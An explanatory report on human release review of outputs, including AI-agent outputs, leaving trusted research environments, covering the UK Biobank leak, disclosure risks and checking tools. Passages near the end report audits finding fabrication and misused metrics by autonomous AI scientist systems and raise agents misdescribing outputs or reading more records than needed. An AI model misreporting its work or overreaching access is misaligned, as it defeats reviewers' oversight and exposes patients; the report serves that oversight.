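# Human review of AI agent outputs leaving restricted data environments

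## What release review is and the two ways it can be wrong

A restricted data environment is a computing environment where people can analyse sensitive data but nothing may leave without permission. In health research it is usually called a trusted research environment or secure data environment. A researcher logs in, analyses data such as hospital records on the environment's own machines, and then asks to take out a table or chart for a paper. Release review is the check on whether that output may leave. Research services call it output checking, and they call the technical gate the files pass through an airlock.

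Four parties have a stake in the decision to release an output. The data holder is the organisation responsible for the data, and it sets the terms of access. The researcher wants to take results out, and may hand some of the work to an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools. Anything the agent produces inside the environment needs the same permission to leave as the researcher's own work. The reviewer decides whether an output may leave. In SATRE's *Output Management*, part of a reference architecture for such environments, the reviewer sorts outputs by type, judges the disclosure risk of each, and records what left, when and on whose authority. An output is disclosive if someone could learn protected information from it, alone or in combination with other material. The people whom the data describe bear the harm of a wrong release but take no part in the process.

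Data holders commonly group their safeguards under the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of a four-part model at Britain's Office for National Statistics. The data holder approves only suitable uses of the data ("safe projects"), vets the researchers ("safe people"), removes or coarsens identifying details before anyone sees them ("safe data"), and ensures that the analysis happens somewhere secure ("safe settings"). Release review belongs to the fifth safeguard, "safe outputs". HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs*, guidance from the national institute for health data research, sets the principle that only non-disclosive output may leave, and requires whoever runs the environment to document the checking openly and to offer an appeal. The other four safeguards apply before or during the analysis, so release review is the only point at which someone examines what is about to leave.

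### The missing check at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026 it discovered that sellers in China were offering some of the data online. Its board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate, and the committee's June report is the fullest account of what happened (UK Biobank, 2026). All five members already sat on the charity's committees, though an outside risk expert advised them and wrote a separate commentary.

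From 2012, approved researchers downloaded de-identified UK Biobank data, meaning records without names, addresses or health service numbers, to their own computers. In mid-2024 UK Biobank moved almost all work onto a cloud service, its Research Analysis Platform, and blocked downloads of the data files it supplied there. Researchers still needed their results, so they could download files they had made themselves, and nobody checked what those files contained. A policy, backed by compulsory training, forbade researchers to turn participant-level data (records with a row for each person) into a "results" file, but no technical control enforced it. A user could open a protected file, alter it, save it as a result and download it. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases it traced, individuals modified the data and then exported them.

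The charity claimed to follow the Five Safes, but under "safe outputs" it listed its review of researchers' publications, which differs from the check that HDR UK describes. The data leave long before a paper appears, and a person who wants to sell records does not need to write one.

The gap was publicly known. In March 2026 the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential observed in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking". A month earlier, the charity had invited bids for an automated checking system in *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026), having estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff. It had also agreed with NHS England and the government in 2025 to keep family doctors' records off the platform until output checks existed.

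On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download, but three appeared to offer participants' records. UK Biobank's analysts traced one to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital, where the lead researcher confirmed that a postgraduate not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. They traced another to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had done much the same. The dataset behind the third had gone to a project at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, but the identifiers in the seller's screenshot belonged to a project at the Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, and there is no clear explanation of how the two were combined.

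Early descriptions of the episode need some correction. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told the House of Commons on 23 April that this was "a legitimate download" by an accredited organisation (Hansard, 2026). That no longer fits two of the three listings, where the exporter had no right to be on the platform. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* uses the word "attack", but the committee described people with working logins and no break-in from outside. Murray also said that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The seller made that claim in the listing, but the screenshots they sent to UK Biobank showed only a subset.

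The committee acknowledged that its account relies heavily on what the hospitals and lead researchers told the charity, with little chance of independent verification. It does not know who the sellers were or what they wanted. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, and it knows of no participant who has been re-identified without their cooperation. When the committee reported, UK Biobank had only begun to review the platform's audit logs, which may be incomplete.

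The committee attributed the exports to people, and its account of the incident does not mention AI agents. The report discusses AI elsewhere, as a future means of re-identifying participants, as a risk because trained models might reproduce the records they learned from, and as part of the planned checking system. But an agent with a working login could have used the same gap to save altered records as results, whether or not its user intended it.

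On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone and terminated the analyses then running. Its first announced remedy, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*, was daily monitoring and a strict limit on the size of exported files. A size limit makes bulk theft harder, but a very small table can disclose something about the few people in it. By June the condition for reopening had become an output check. The chief executive, Collins (2026), then announced in *UKB-RAP* a phased return from September, at first without downloads. The platform was still shut at the end of September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 November, cited Collins's 22 October statement that an outside security firm had cleared the platform and that the charity was awaiting approval from the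 government and the health data controllers.

### Four outcomes and three rates

A reviewer can approve or refuse an output, and the output can be disclosive or safe. Refusal here includes requiring cuts before release, such as removing rows from a table.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer refuses or cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is disclosive | False release (a) | Correct refusal (b) |
| Output is safe | Correct release (c) | False refusal (d) |

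The miss rate is the share of disclosive outputs that reviewers approve, a/(a+b). The false refusal rate is the share of safe outputs that they refuse or needlessly cut, d/(c+d). Prevalence is the share of all submitted outputs that are disclosive, (a+b)/(a+b+c+d), and does not depend on how well reviewers judge them.

An invented example shows why prevalence still matters. Suppose a service receives 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are disclosive, a prevalence of 2%. Its reviewers approve 4 of those 20, a miss rate of 20%, and refuse 49 of the 980 safe outputs, a false refusal rate of 5%. Fewer than one in 200 of their 935 approvals is wrong, but about three in four of their 65 refusals are. A manager who audits the approvals will find almost no errors, although a fifth of the disclosive outputs are being released. A researcher who compares notes with colleagues will conclude that the reviewers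 rarely have good reason to refuse. Both impressions result from the low prevalence.

It is easy to reduce either error rate to zero by ignoring the other. Until April 2026, UK Biobank's platform let out every file that a user had labelled a result, so for those files the miss rate was 100% and the false refusal rate was zero. The closure reversed both rates within a morning, because neither participants' records nor safe results could leave the platform.

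Sorting outputs into the table's two rows is hard because whether an output is disclosive depends on what else an outsider can obtain, including material not yet published. When asked in the Commons whether someone could piece identities together from the Biobank data, Murray said he could not give a complete assurance, though he thought it would take very advanced methods, according to Hansard. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee found little hard evidence on re-identification and recommended outside research on it. In the meantime, data holders use working rules to decide. In its guidance on publications, UK Biobank tells researchers to round or suppress very small numbers, and asks for at least 100 participants in each cell of a web page that lets visitors browse summary statistics. "Safe" in the table therefore means that the data holder has chosen to accept the risk.

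Disclosure review checks whether an output reveals information about people, not whether it is scientifically correct. A reviewer can properly release a regression with the wrong variables, or a conclusion that the data do not support, provided that it reveals nothing about anyone. The reviewer may also have to delay a sound and important finding because one cell of its table describes two patients.

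### Why one error hides and the other is lost in the log

UK Biobank learned that its data were for sale from a stranger's email. It already had a contractor who searched the internet and the dark web for its data, and a platform provider who reported unusual downloads after the event, but none of its controls detected any of the listings. The committee's outside expert thought that without the tip-off the charity might never have known of the sale, even though the sellers advertised publicly. Someone who takes a file and keeps quiet about it gives nobody a reason to look for it, and a reviewer who has approved a disclosive table hears nothing more about it. Any count of known false releases is therefore a minimum, possibly far below the true number.

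By contrast, someone who cares about a refusal learns of it within minutes. The closure is only a rough parallel, since no reviewer had judged anybody's file, but researchers reacted quickly. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers at 12:15 on 23 April, and most of the 97 support requests about the incident that arrived by 7 May came in that first day. Researchers wrote that they were going to miss thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funded milestones.

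Yet an ordinary false refusal is seldom recorded as a mistake. The researcher merges a few categories, resubmits the table and gets it approved. The log then contains a refusal followed by an approval, just as it would if the reviewer had caught a real problem and the researcher had fixed it. If the researcher drops the table instead, the log contains only the refusal. The appeal that HDR UK asks for can put an error on record, but only if the requester thinks the table is worth appealing over.

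So reviewers get lopsided feedback. Disappointed researchers press them to approve releases from week to week, but perhaps once in several years a scandal creates strong pressure to refuse, as when the Oversight Committee called for "minimal tolerance for risk" in data security. Reviewers can't learn their miss rate or false refusal rate from either kind of pressure.

Under these conditions, release review can go wrong in three ways that may go unnoticed for a long time. Reviewer fatigue is a loss of accuracy caused by workload, time on task or monotony. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without an examination that could have changed the decision. In the invented example, a reviewer who approved all 1,000 outputs without opening them would still be right 98% of the time. Overcautious restriction is refusing or cutting outputs whose release would carry acceptable risk.

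## What agents submit and how each kind of output can disclose data

How easily a reviewer misses a disclosive output depends a good deal on the kind of file. A reviewer can read a small table in full in a minute. A trained model may consist of millions of numbers that a reader cannot interpret. Graphs, regression results, code, written summaries and saved data files fall between the two. An agent given a broad instruction, such as to analyse a year of hospital admissions and write up the findings, may submit all of these in one request.

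### Tables

A table becomes disclosive when a cell describes too few people. If a table of diagnoses by district shows one person with a rare disease, a neighbour may guess who it is and then read the rest of the row. Research services therefore require a minimum number of people in each cell.

A zero in a table can also disclose data. If a table shows that none of the residents of a care home tested negative for an infection, anyone who knows a resident learns that person's result, however many residents the table covers. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, call this "class disclosure". They also point out that some zeros are inevitable and that others are the finding itself, as when nobody with a certain gene has a disease. Most services therefore let reviewers use judgement on zeros instead of banning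 them.

Tables are the easiest outputs to check because the reviewer can see everything in them, and software can do much of the counting. The reviewer needs to know how many people each cell represents, which may differ from the number of records. For example, twelve admissions can belong to one patient. A plain-text format such as CSV helps because the file contains only the visible values, whereas a spreadsheet workbook can include hidden sheets or a copy of the data used to produce a summary.

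### Differencing

Two tables that are each safe alone can together disclose a person's data. Suppose a service requires at least 10 patients behind any average. One table gives a mean treatment cost of 500 for 12 patients, and another gives a mean of 440 for 11 of the same 12. Both meet the rule. But treatment cost 6,000 in total for the 12 patients (12 × 500) and 4,840 for the 11 (11 × 440), so the remaining patient's treatment cost 1,160. Specialists in disclosure control call this differencing.

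An outsider still has to work out who the twelfth patient is, but the rule that separates the two groups often reveals this. If the smaller table leaves out patients over 100 years old, a local newspaper may be enough to identify the patient. Rounding gives only limited protection. If the service had rounded both means to the nearest 10, the first total would lie between 5,940 and 6,060 and the second between 4,785 and 4,895. The missing patient's cost would still be between 1,045 and 1,275, more than twice the average of the others.

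Researchers working by hand tend to request a main analysis and a few checks on it. An agent can run dozens of variants of the same analysis in an afternoon, with and without outliers, with an age limit of 65 or 66, or with incomplete records dropped or filled in. Many of these variants differ by only a few patients, so subtracting one table from another can reveal information about those few. The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of tables. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n tables, so 5 released tables make 10 pairs and 40 make 780. Most of those pairs will be harmless, because an exact subtraction needs one group to contain the other. But three or more tables can also be combined this way. For example, subtracting the figures for men and women from the total leaves the figure for anyone recorded as neither.

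A reviewer can't find any of this by looking at each table on its own. They have to compare it with the rest of the request, the project's earlier releases and, where other projects use the same data, those projects' releases. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) interpret the guidelines as describing the same problem, that several aggregates from one dataset can reveal more together than each does alone.

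Reviewers can compare tables much more easily if each table comes with its inclusion rule and an exact count of people for the reviewer's use. They can then spot groups that differ by one person, such as groups of 12 and 11. They also need to check groups of equal size, because swapping one patient for another leaves the count unchanged but reveals the difference between the two patients' costs. It also helps if the researcher fixes one study population at the start and requests only the variants that the paper will use, because an outsider cannot subtract tables that never leave the environment.

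### Graphs and regression results

A graph can look like a summary and still show individual people. Each dot in a scatter plot is usually one person, and the outlying dot on a box plot is the most extreme patient in the study. In a small group, a survival curve steps down at each death. Reviewers often can't see the underlying numbers in a graph, so they need the counts behind each bar, dot or step to apply the same minimum count as for a table. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, a British manual from the SACRO project on semi-automatic output checking, has a separate chapter on graphs. A flat image is the easiest format to check. An interactive chart usually contains the data points it draws, including any that appear only when the reader hovers over them.

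Regression results are usually safer than they look, because each coefficient is estimated from everyone in the sample. They can disclose data when a model has almost as many coefficients as people, because it then begins to reproduce individual records. According to Preen and Smith, research services typically require the number of records to exceed the number of parameters by at least 10.

That rule alone would not protect the expensive patient in the differencing example. Suppose a researcher regresses the 12 patients' costs on a single yes-or-no variable that is "yes" only for that patient. The intercept is 440, the mean of the other 11, and the coefficient is 720. Together they add up to 1,160, which is that patient's cost. The model has two parameters and 12 records, so it meets the rule exactly. To catch this, the reviewer has to know how many people fall into each category of each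 variable. Residuals and fitted values should stay inside, since there is one of each for every person. The researcher should export the coefficients as a plain-text table rather than in the statistical package's own saved results file, which often includes the data.

### Code, notebooks and written summaries

Analysis code should contain no data, but in practice some gets in. A researcher may type a patient's number into a line that excludes a faulty record. An agent that reads real rows while debugging may leave a comment noting that a certain patient has two dates of death. File paths and error messages can include names. The reviewer can see all of this, but finding one such line among two thousand takes patience.

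Notebooks pose a greater disclosure risk than plain scripts. A notebook combines code, commentary and the results of the last run in one file, and most analyses begin by displaying the first few rows of the data. Unless someone clears the results before submission, the file still contains those rows. Services can avoid this by accepting only plain scripts and requiring results to be requested separately as tables.

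In a written summary, the sentence "the only patient under 30 recovered after a second transplant" is equivalent to a table cell with a count of one, but software that counts table cells will not find it. A reviewer who reads every word can also miss a disclosure, because it may depend on an age in one paragraph and a hospital in another. Identifying people from such details has also become easier. Brännvall and colleagues cite work in which language models made it feasible to link free-text records at scale.

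Agents write a lot of this prose, and their fluency can make a careless summary look careful. The little evidence on how well such prose protects people's privacy comes from a different setting, American health insurance. In *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026), agents wrote reports on 100 claims at high risk of denial, and one of the agents checked each draft for privacy before release. A language model then rated 98 of the 100 released reports fully compliant with privacy rules. Because the rating came from an AI system, it doesn't show how many disclosive sentences a trained person would have found.

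A service can make summaries checkable by requiring every number and every statement about a group to cite a table in the same request. The reviewer then checks the tables, and checks the text only for anything they don't support. A stricter option is to release only the tables and have the researcher, or an agent outside the environment, write the prose from them.

### Three saved files from PIONEER

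Reviewers at PIONEER, a research environment for acute care data at University Hospitals Birmingham, have caught patient data in files that looked like ordinary results. *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* (Baragilly, Topham and colleagues, 2026) recreates three of these cases with invented records so that other services can see what the files looked like. In the original cases, the reviewers removed the patient data before anything left the environment.

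One researcher asked to release performance figures from an AI algorithm. The researcher had saved them with "pickle", a Python tool that writes data in the computer's memory to a file with one command. The file also contained the table of patient records used to train the algorithm. Neither Python nor the data package issued a warning. Pickle files are binary and unreadable in a text editor, so the reviewers had to load the file back into Python, where the records were easy to recognise.

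In a more awkward case, the file was a list containing a dictionary of several trained models and their performance figures. The figures were harmless, but one of the models was a support vector machine, a type of classifier that keeps some of its training examples, which in this case were patient records. The values in these records did not look like ages or blood pressures because they had been rescaled by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The same researcher had asked to export population aggregates that would have allowed anyone to reverse the rescaling. The reviewers found the records only because someone knew how this type of model works and looked inside it, layer by layer.

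The remaining case was a report in HTML, the format of web pages, which is plain text and so should have been easy to check. The software that generated the report had embedded whole Excel files in it, encoded as long strings of letters and digits. Those files contained unsuppressed patient counts, some as low as one. The reviewers found the files by opening the report in a text editor instead of a browser, and they needed specialist knowledge to recognise the strings.

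File size was a poor guide in all three cases. A table of aggregates usually takes up a few kilobytes and a table of patient records often more than a megabyte, but binary files and web reports vary so much in size that it reveals little about their contents, and the support vector machine was small. However, Baragilly and colleagues report that an unusually large file several times prompted the closer look that uncovered patient data. Large size is therefore a reason to inspect a file, but small files need checking too.

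File format was no better a guide, since one of the three files was text. The reviewer needs to be able to see everything in the file without decoding it. Baragilly and colleagues recommend exporting plain-text aggregates with small numbers suppressed, and formatting them outside the restricted environment. They would prohibit binary files where possible, because software that converts them into readable tables works only for the code libraries it recognises and needs constant maintenance. They chose the cases to illustrate how files can disclose data, and make no claim about how often such files occur.

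### Trained models

A trained model is the hardest output to review, even when, unlike the support vector machine, it contains no records. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a saved model file contains: the model's structure, the numerical parameters it learned, and sometimes configuration details such as variable names. A reviewer can read the variable names, but the parameters are far too numerous and entangled to inspect, so seeing nothing disclosive in them is no evidence that they are safe. The same group interviewed staff at 14 British and 6 foreign environments and found no mature process for checking models at any of them. That was five years ago, and better tools now exist.

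Most of those tools are based on membership inference, an attempt to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, perhaps from another source, and gives it to the model. Models tend to make more confident and more accurate predictions for records they trained on. To judge whether the prediction is suspiciously good, the attacker trains comparison models, known as shadow models, without the record, and in some versions trains others with it. The attacker then compares the real model's behaviour with theirs. A common version needs 50 to 100 shadow models. Even a yes-or-no answer can be harmful. If all the training data came from patients of an HIV clinic, learning that a person's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

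SACRO-ML is a free set of tools that lets a research environment try such attacks on a model before releasing it. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, describe checks at two points. Before training, the software warns the researcher about risky settings. For example, a decision tree sorts people into ever smaller groups, and some packages by default allow a group of one person, which recreates the small-cell problem. The environment can set its own minimum group size in a file that researchers cannot edit. After training, the software detects whether someone has changed the settings without retraining the model.

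After a model is trained, SACRO-ML runs membership inference attacks on it in the usual form and in a worst-case form. The worst-case attack learns from the model's outputs on the actual training and test records, an advantage few real attackers would have. Smith and colleagues include it because nobody can control which attacks people will try once a model is released. SACRO-ML also tests attribute inference, which checks whether an attacker who knows every value in a record except one could infer the missing value from the model's confidence. Any useful model allows some good guesses about anyone, so the software counts a leak only when the attack is more successful on people in the training data than on people outside it. The software puts the results in a report for the reviewer.

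These attacks take a lot of computing, so Preen and Smith looked for less demanding ways to filter out risky models first. In the tree-based models they tested, the same settings were relatively risky across datasets, so simple rules can steer researchers away from them. Riskier models were no more accurate, which suggests that researchers can avoid them without losing much accuracy. Preen and Smith also applied the counting rules for tables and regressions to finished models. Models that failed these checks were usually vulnerable to attack, so a failure can justify refusing a model. However, some vulnerable models passed, so the checks cannot certify a model as safe.

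Brännvall and colleagues make a similar argument about the attacks themselves. A failed attack may mean that the model is safe or that the attack was weak. If a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, it will on average flag one of 1,000 training records by chance. If the model also exposes two or three people, their flags will be hard to distinguish from false ones. Averaging over all the records makes this worse, because the people most at risk are often the unusual ones. The European draft guidelines apply to AI models and require the risk of re-identification to be insignificant for every individual. They call for testing but do not specify how to design a test or how much weight to give a reassuring result, and they do not mention the review of outputs leaving a secure environment.

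*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* proposes treating the attack as a measuring instrument. Before relying on it, testers should try it on models with a known leak, establish the smallest leak it can detect, and report that figure with the result. They should be sufficiently independent of whoever decides on the release. It is best to test before release, while the training data are still available and it is known whose records they contain. Once the data are deleted, the environment can no longer compare models trained with and without a given person's records.

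The paper, from a Swedish research institute, takes an engineering perspective and leaves the legal questions open, and the guidelines may change after consultation. Whatever the final text, though, the paper's practical point that nobody can recall a model file after handing it over will still hold. If a stronger attack appears in three years, it will work on every copy. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, can put a mathematical limit on what any attacker learns about one person, but it makes the model less precise. Alternatively, the data holder can keep the model and let outsiders send it queries. The holder can then limit or stop the service, but can't take back answers already given.

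Some environments refuse to release any AI model. This is the current policy of UK LLC (2026), which links British long-term population studies to other records. Others ask for paperwork before they test a model. Findata, the Finnish authority for secondary use of health data, has applicants complete a questionnaire about how they built the model and what it is for. The RELEASE-AI framework, described in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026), sorts projects into tiers by the likelihood of an attack and the sensitivity of what might leak, so a simple model need not go through the same tests as a large one. Many papers need only the performance table, so the model can stay inside the environment.

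### What is different about agent-made material

Research services have published very little about agents working behind a release review. The closest accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe agents in other closed settings. *RESCUE*, a system of four agents that screens hospital records for signs of rare disease, runs inside the firewall of a children's hospital with web browsing switched off. In *BiomechAgent* (2026), a language model in the cloud writes code to analyse patients' movements, and the code runs on the server that holds the data. Neither account describes a reviewer who decides what may leave.

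Arrangements like BiomechAgent's need care in a restricted environment because anything an agent passes to an outside model, including a few rows in an error message, has already left the environment. Most such environments are cut off from the internet, so the agent's language model would have to run inside. In a guest article for DARE UK, a British programme for sensitive-data research, researchers at University College London and their colleagues urge environments to offer such local models. UK LLC's policy has moved in the other direction. In December 2025 it still allowed researchers to ask to bring AI models into the environment, but by May 2026 it banned all pre-trained models, which rules out the usual kind of agent.

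For now, the effects of agents on release review have to be inferred from what agents do elsewhere. The most predictable effect is more output to review. In mathematics and computing research, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that its authors' own agent runs "outpaced our capacity to review" and describes another system that generated 86 papers, of which human reviewers read 33. A research environment that allows agents without limiting requests is likely to face the same pressure, and its reviewers must also compare each new table with all the earlier ones.

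It is also likely that nobody will have read the code, because an agent that writes a script, runs it and delivers a finished table gives its user little reason to open the script. British government guidance, *AI coding assistants for developers in HMG*, expects programmers to understand AI-written code and makes them solely responsible for the changes. Before agents, the person who submitted a table had usually written the code behind it and could tell the reviewer whether each row represented a patient or an admission.

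The agent's code may also contain errors that are hard to notice. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight language models small enough to run on consumer hardware. Each powered an agent that prepared data from Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England since their teens. The tests ran in a closed local setting, without a release review. The best model got 86% of the 102 variables right. A weaker model's scripts ran without warnings and produced normal-looking variables, but gave some missing values the wrong code. This mistake reversed the apparent relationship between having a job at 19 and income at 32, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed it.

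Errors in variables and labels matter in release review, even though it does not judge whether findings are correct, because reviewers rely on those variables and labels to judge disclosure. For example, an agent that confuses the column identifying patients with the column identifying admissions could submit a table headed "12 patients" in which all twelve admissions belong to one person. The table would appear to meet the minimum count, and the reviewer could not detect the error from the table alone.

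The same caution applies to whatever the agent writes about its own output. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that audits of fully autonomous "AI scientist" systems found misused metrics and fabrication alongside many coding failures. Those systems were doing open-ended research, not preparing release requests, and nobody seems to have measured how often an agent's description of an output is false. For now, reviewers should verify a note such as "aggregates only, all counts above 10". *From FAIR to AWARE* recommends that agents submit their results with the code, software environment and data versions needed to reproduce them. In a restricted data environment, that would let the reviewer rerun the analysis and count the people directly.

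Release review covers only the outputs an agent submits, and a reviewer cannot tell from a harmless table which records the agent opened to make it. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026), a study of medical agents, argues that an agent should open a patient's record only when the task requires it, even if it has permission to open more. To check whether an agent followed this rule, the data holder needs a log of what it read.

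## How a request moves from submission to release

Suppose a researcher is studying a complication of keyhole knee surgery across one health region. An agent has analysed a year of operations inside the restricted data environment and produced this table, which the researcher wants to publish. The figures are invented for this example.

| Age at operation | Patients | Had the complication |
|---|---|---|
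| Under 50 | 140 | 12 |
| 50 to 69 | 310 | 31 |
| 70 and over | 95 | 6 |
| All ages | 545 | 49 |

The service requires at least 10 people in every cell, but only 6 patients in the oldest group had the complication. The request goes through the steps below before the table can leave the environment. Services divide the work differently. AI pre-review, in which an AI model assesses the request before a human decides, is optional.

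| Step | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Files, their purpose and a description of each | The researcher | A request that an outsider can follow | The description is wrong |
| Automated checks | Outputs and the counts behind them | Software, within limits that the data holder sets | A pass or fail for each cell or file | The software can't read the file or compare it with others |
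| AI pre-review | The request and the automated results | An AI model, provisionally | An opinion with reasons | The opinion is wrong and the reviewer follows it |
| Human decision | Everything above | The reviewer | Approval, request for changes, refusal or escalation | The reviewer lacks time, knowledge or independence |
| Release | The approved file | The airlock, by checking for a valid approval | A copy outside the environment | The file has changed since the approval |
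| Record and appeal | The file, the decision and the reasons | The service, or another reviewer on appeal | A history that others can audit | The record doesn't show what the reviewer saw |

### What the researcher declares

The reviewer may know nothing about the project, so the researcher has to explain it in the request. For the knee table, the researcher would give the research question, confirm that the numbers are counts of patients rather than operations, and list any earlier releases about the same people. If an agent did the analysis, the researcher should mention this and include the code.

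*E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* (Churches, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for building restricted data environments on Amazon's cloud. One university and three government agencies in Australia have adopted the system. ERICA requires researchers to attest that they have applied disclosure control and that the files contain nothing identifiable. This attestation is worth little if the researcher has not closely examined the agent's output.

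### Automated checks during the analysis

SACRO, the British project behind the output-checking manual mentioned earlier, also produced free software that tests tables and regressions while the researcher is still working. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works. A researcher using Python, R or Stata types the usual command with "acro" in front of it, and the software shows both the result and the outcome of its tests. For the knee table, it would print a second table of the same shape, with "ok" in the cells that pass and "threshold" in the cell with 6 patients.

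The data holder sets the limits in a configuration file. By default, a table cell must include at least 10 people, and regressions must meet the rule on records and parameters described earlier. The software also tests whether one or two contributors dominate a total. For example, a cell of hospital costs fails if two patients account for 90% or more of the sum, because publishing the sum would nearly reveal their costs.

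The researcher can fix a failing cell immediately or request an exception. At the end of the session, the software prompts the researcher for a reason for each output that failed. It then saves the outputs, the reasons and a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the contents change. The software does not check whether the reasons are sound. In a demonstration by Preen and colleagues, the only reason the researcher gives is "Trust me, I'm a professor!", and the software saves it for the reviewer.

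Services can also have the software blank out failing cells. If only the 6 disappeared from the knee table, a reader could recover it by subtracting 12 and 31 from the total of 49. The software prevents this in its pivot tables by removing the failing records before it calculates totals, which would make the total 43. But if the project had already released the true total in another table, a reader could still recover the 6 by subtraction.

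The software would not detect differencing between outputs, because it tests each output on its own. Preen and colleagues explain that services often lack clear rules for comparing outputs. The software also intercepts each command as it runs, and to compare outputs, it would have to find all the other relevant ones. Preen and colleagues are working on a way to flag possible differencing within a session. For now, a pass means only that the output has met the minimum checks that staff would otherwise do by hand.

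The reviewer sees the results in a separate viewer developed by OpenSAFELY, a University of Oxford platform for research on British health records. The viewer highlights failing cells in red and shows the researcher's comments and the relevant code next to the output. The reviewer approves or rejects each file, and the viewer packages only the approved ones for release. The viewer can also open files that the researcher made without SACRO, but it shows no risk analysis for them.

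An agent can use these commands as easily as a person can. It can also make the same table with the ordinary command and attach it as an unsupported file, in which case the reviewer gets no automated result. A service that allows agents could send back any table or regression submitted this way.

### Fixed thresholds and arguable ones

In rules-based review, the threshold is final. The knee table contains a count of 6, which is below the threshold of 10, so it cannot be released as it is. The researcher could combine the two older groups into one of 405 patients with 37 complications, which would pass. But the original table shows the complication in 10% of patients aged 50 to 69 and only about 6% of those aged 70 and over. Combining the groups would hide this drop, which may be the paper's main finding.

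In principles-based review, the threshold is a default that the researcher can challenge. According to Preen and colleagues, the researcher has to show that the output discloses nothing sensitive, that it is important to the research, and that there is a good reason to make an exception. The researcher might argue that the 6 patients could live anywhere in the region and that neighbours would not notice this complication. Someone who knows a patient in the oldest group would learn only that 6 of the 95 had it. The reviewer would compare the table with earlier releases and might then approve it unchanged. If the same numbers came from one small hospital, the reviewer would be more likely to insist on combining the groups.

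A principles-based reviewer can also refuse a table that meets the threshold. If the first row showed 12 patients under 50, all of whom had the complication, both cells would pass, but the row would disclose the outcome of every patient in that group.

The main advantage of fixed rules is certainty, because researchers know in advance what will pass and different reviewers reach the same answer. Staff also need little training, and software can apply the rules without a human reviewer. DataSHIELD, a set of tools for analysing data that the researcher never sees, restricts users to commands with built-in rules and normally has no human output check. However, Preen and colleagues note that some of its rules depart from standard practice, for example by allowing minimum and maximum values, which often belong to one person.

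A fixed threshold applies regardless of context, so a low one lets through more of the disclosive tables and a high one blocks more of the harmless ones. Principles-based review allows a service to set a cautious threshold, because a researcher with a good case can still get a table released. But the service has to train both reviewers and researchers, and accept that two competent reviewers will sometimes disagree.

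SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) summarises workshops with staff from research environments, who generally used principles-based review. They said exceptions came up most weeks or every few weeks, usually involving small numbers or differencing.

Agents could make exceptions far more common. Arguing for an exception takes effort, which gives researchers a reason to do it only for the tables they need, but an agent can write a plausible argument for every failing cell in minutes. Principles-based review also relies on the researcher knowing the data better than the reviewer, which may not be true if an agent did the work. I know of no measurements of either effect, but a service could guard against both by accepting exception requests only from a person who can answer questions about the table.

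### Who makes the human decision

The reviewer can approve the knee table or ask for changes, such as combining the older groups. They can also refuse a request outright, as they would if it contained patient records. If they can't judge the risk, perhaps because the file is an unfamiliar kind of model, they can escalate the request to a more senior or specialised colleague.

A useful request for changes identifies the problem and suggests a remedy. In an example from SACRO, a table cell describes the only Asian man in an area to have had a heart attack. The software marks the table red, but a person still reviews it and tells the researcher why the table cannot leave the environment. The researcher then merges the man's group into a broader one or removes the identifying information.

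The consensus statement says that in Britain two expert staff usually check each output. It would let services use one when software has checked the output first, and it advises them to monitor the error rates of both staff and software.

Services also differ in how close the reviewer is to the project. *The challenges of replication* (Williams, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes repeating a study of diabetes and COVID-19 in a second research environment and records how the two environments differed. At NHS England, an independent team checks that results are safe and that the researcher has justified them with enough context. In the Greater Manchester Care Record, where the original study took place, another analyst was supposed to check results before export, but no technical control enforced this. The next version was to have an independent check that researchers could not bypass.

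In ERICA, a Project Controller approves exports. The chief investigator can take this role or assign it to someone else, and the data custodian sometimes specifies who should hold it. A controller from the research team knows the data and may notice a mislabelled table that an outsider would miss. However, a chief investigator has an interest in getting the results published.

Churches and colleagues describe two safeguards in ERICA. A different account holder must approve each export, so a borrowed login like those in the UK Biobank cases would not be enough on its own. ERICA also keeps a full copy of every exported file, which data custodians can inspect later. This could expose a careless controller, but only after the file has left.

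### An AI agent as the first of two reviewers

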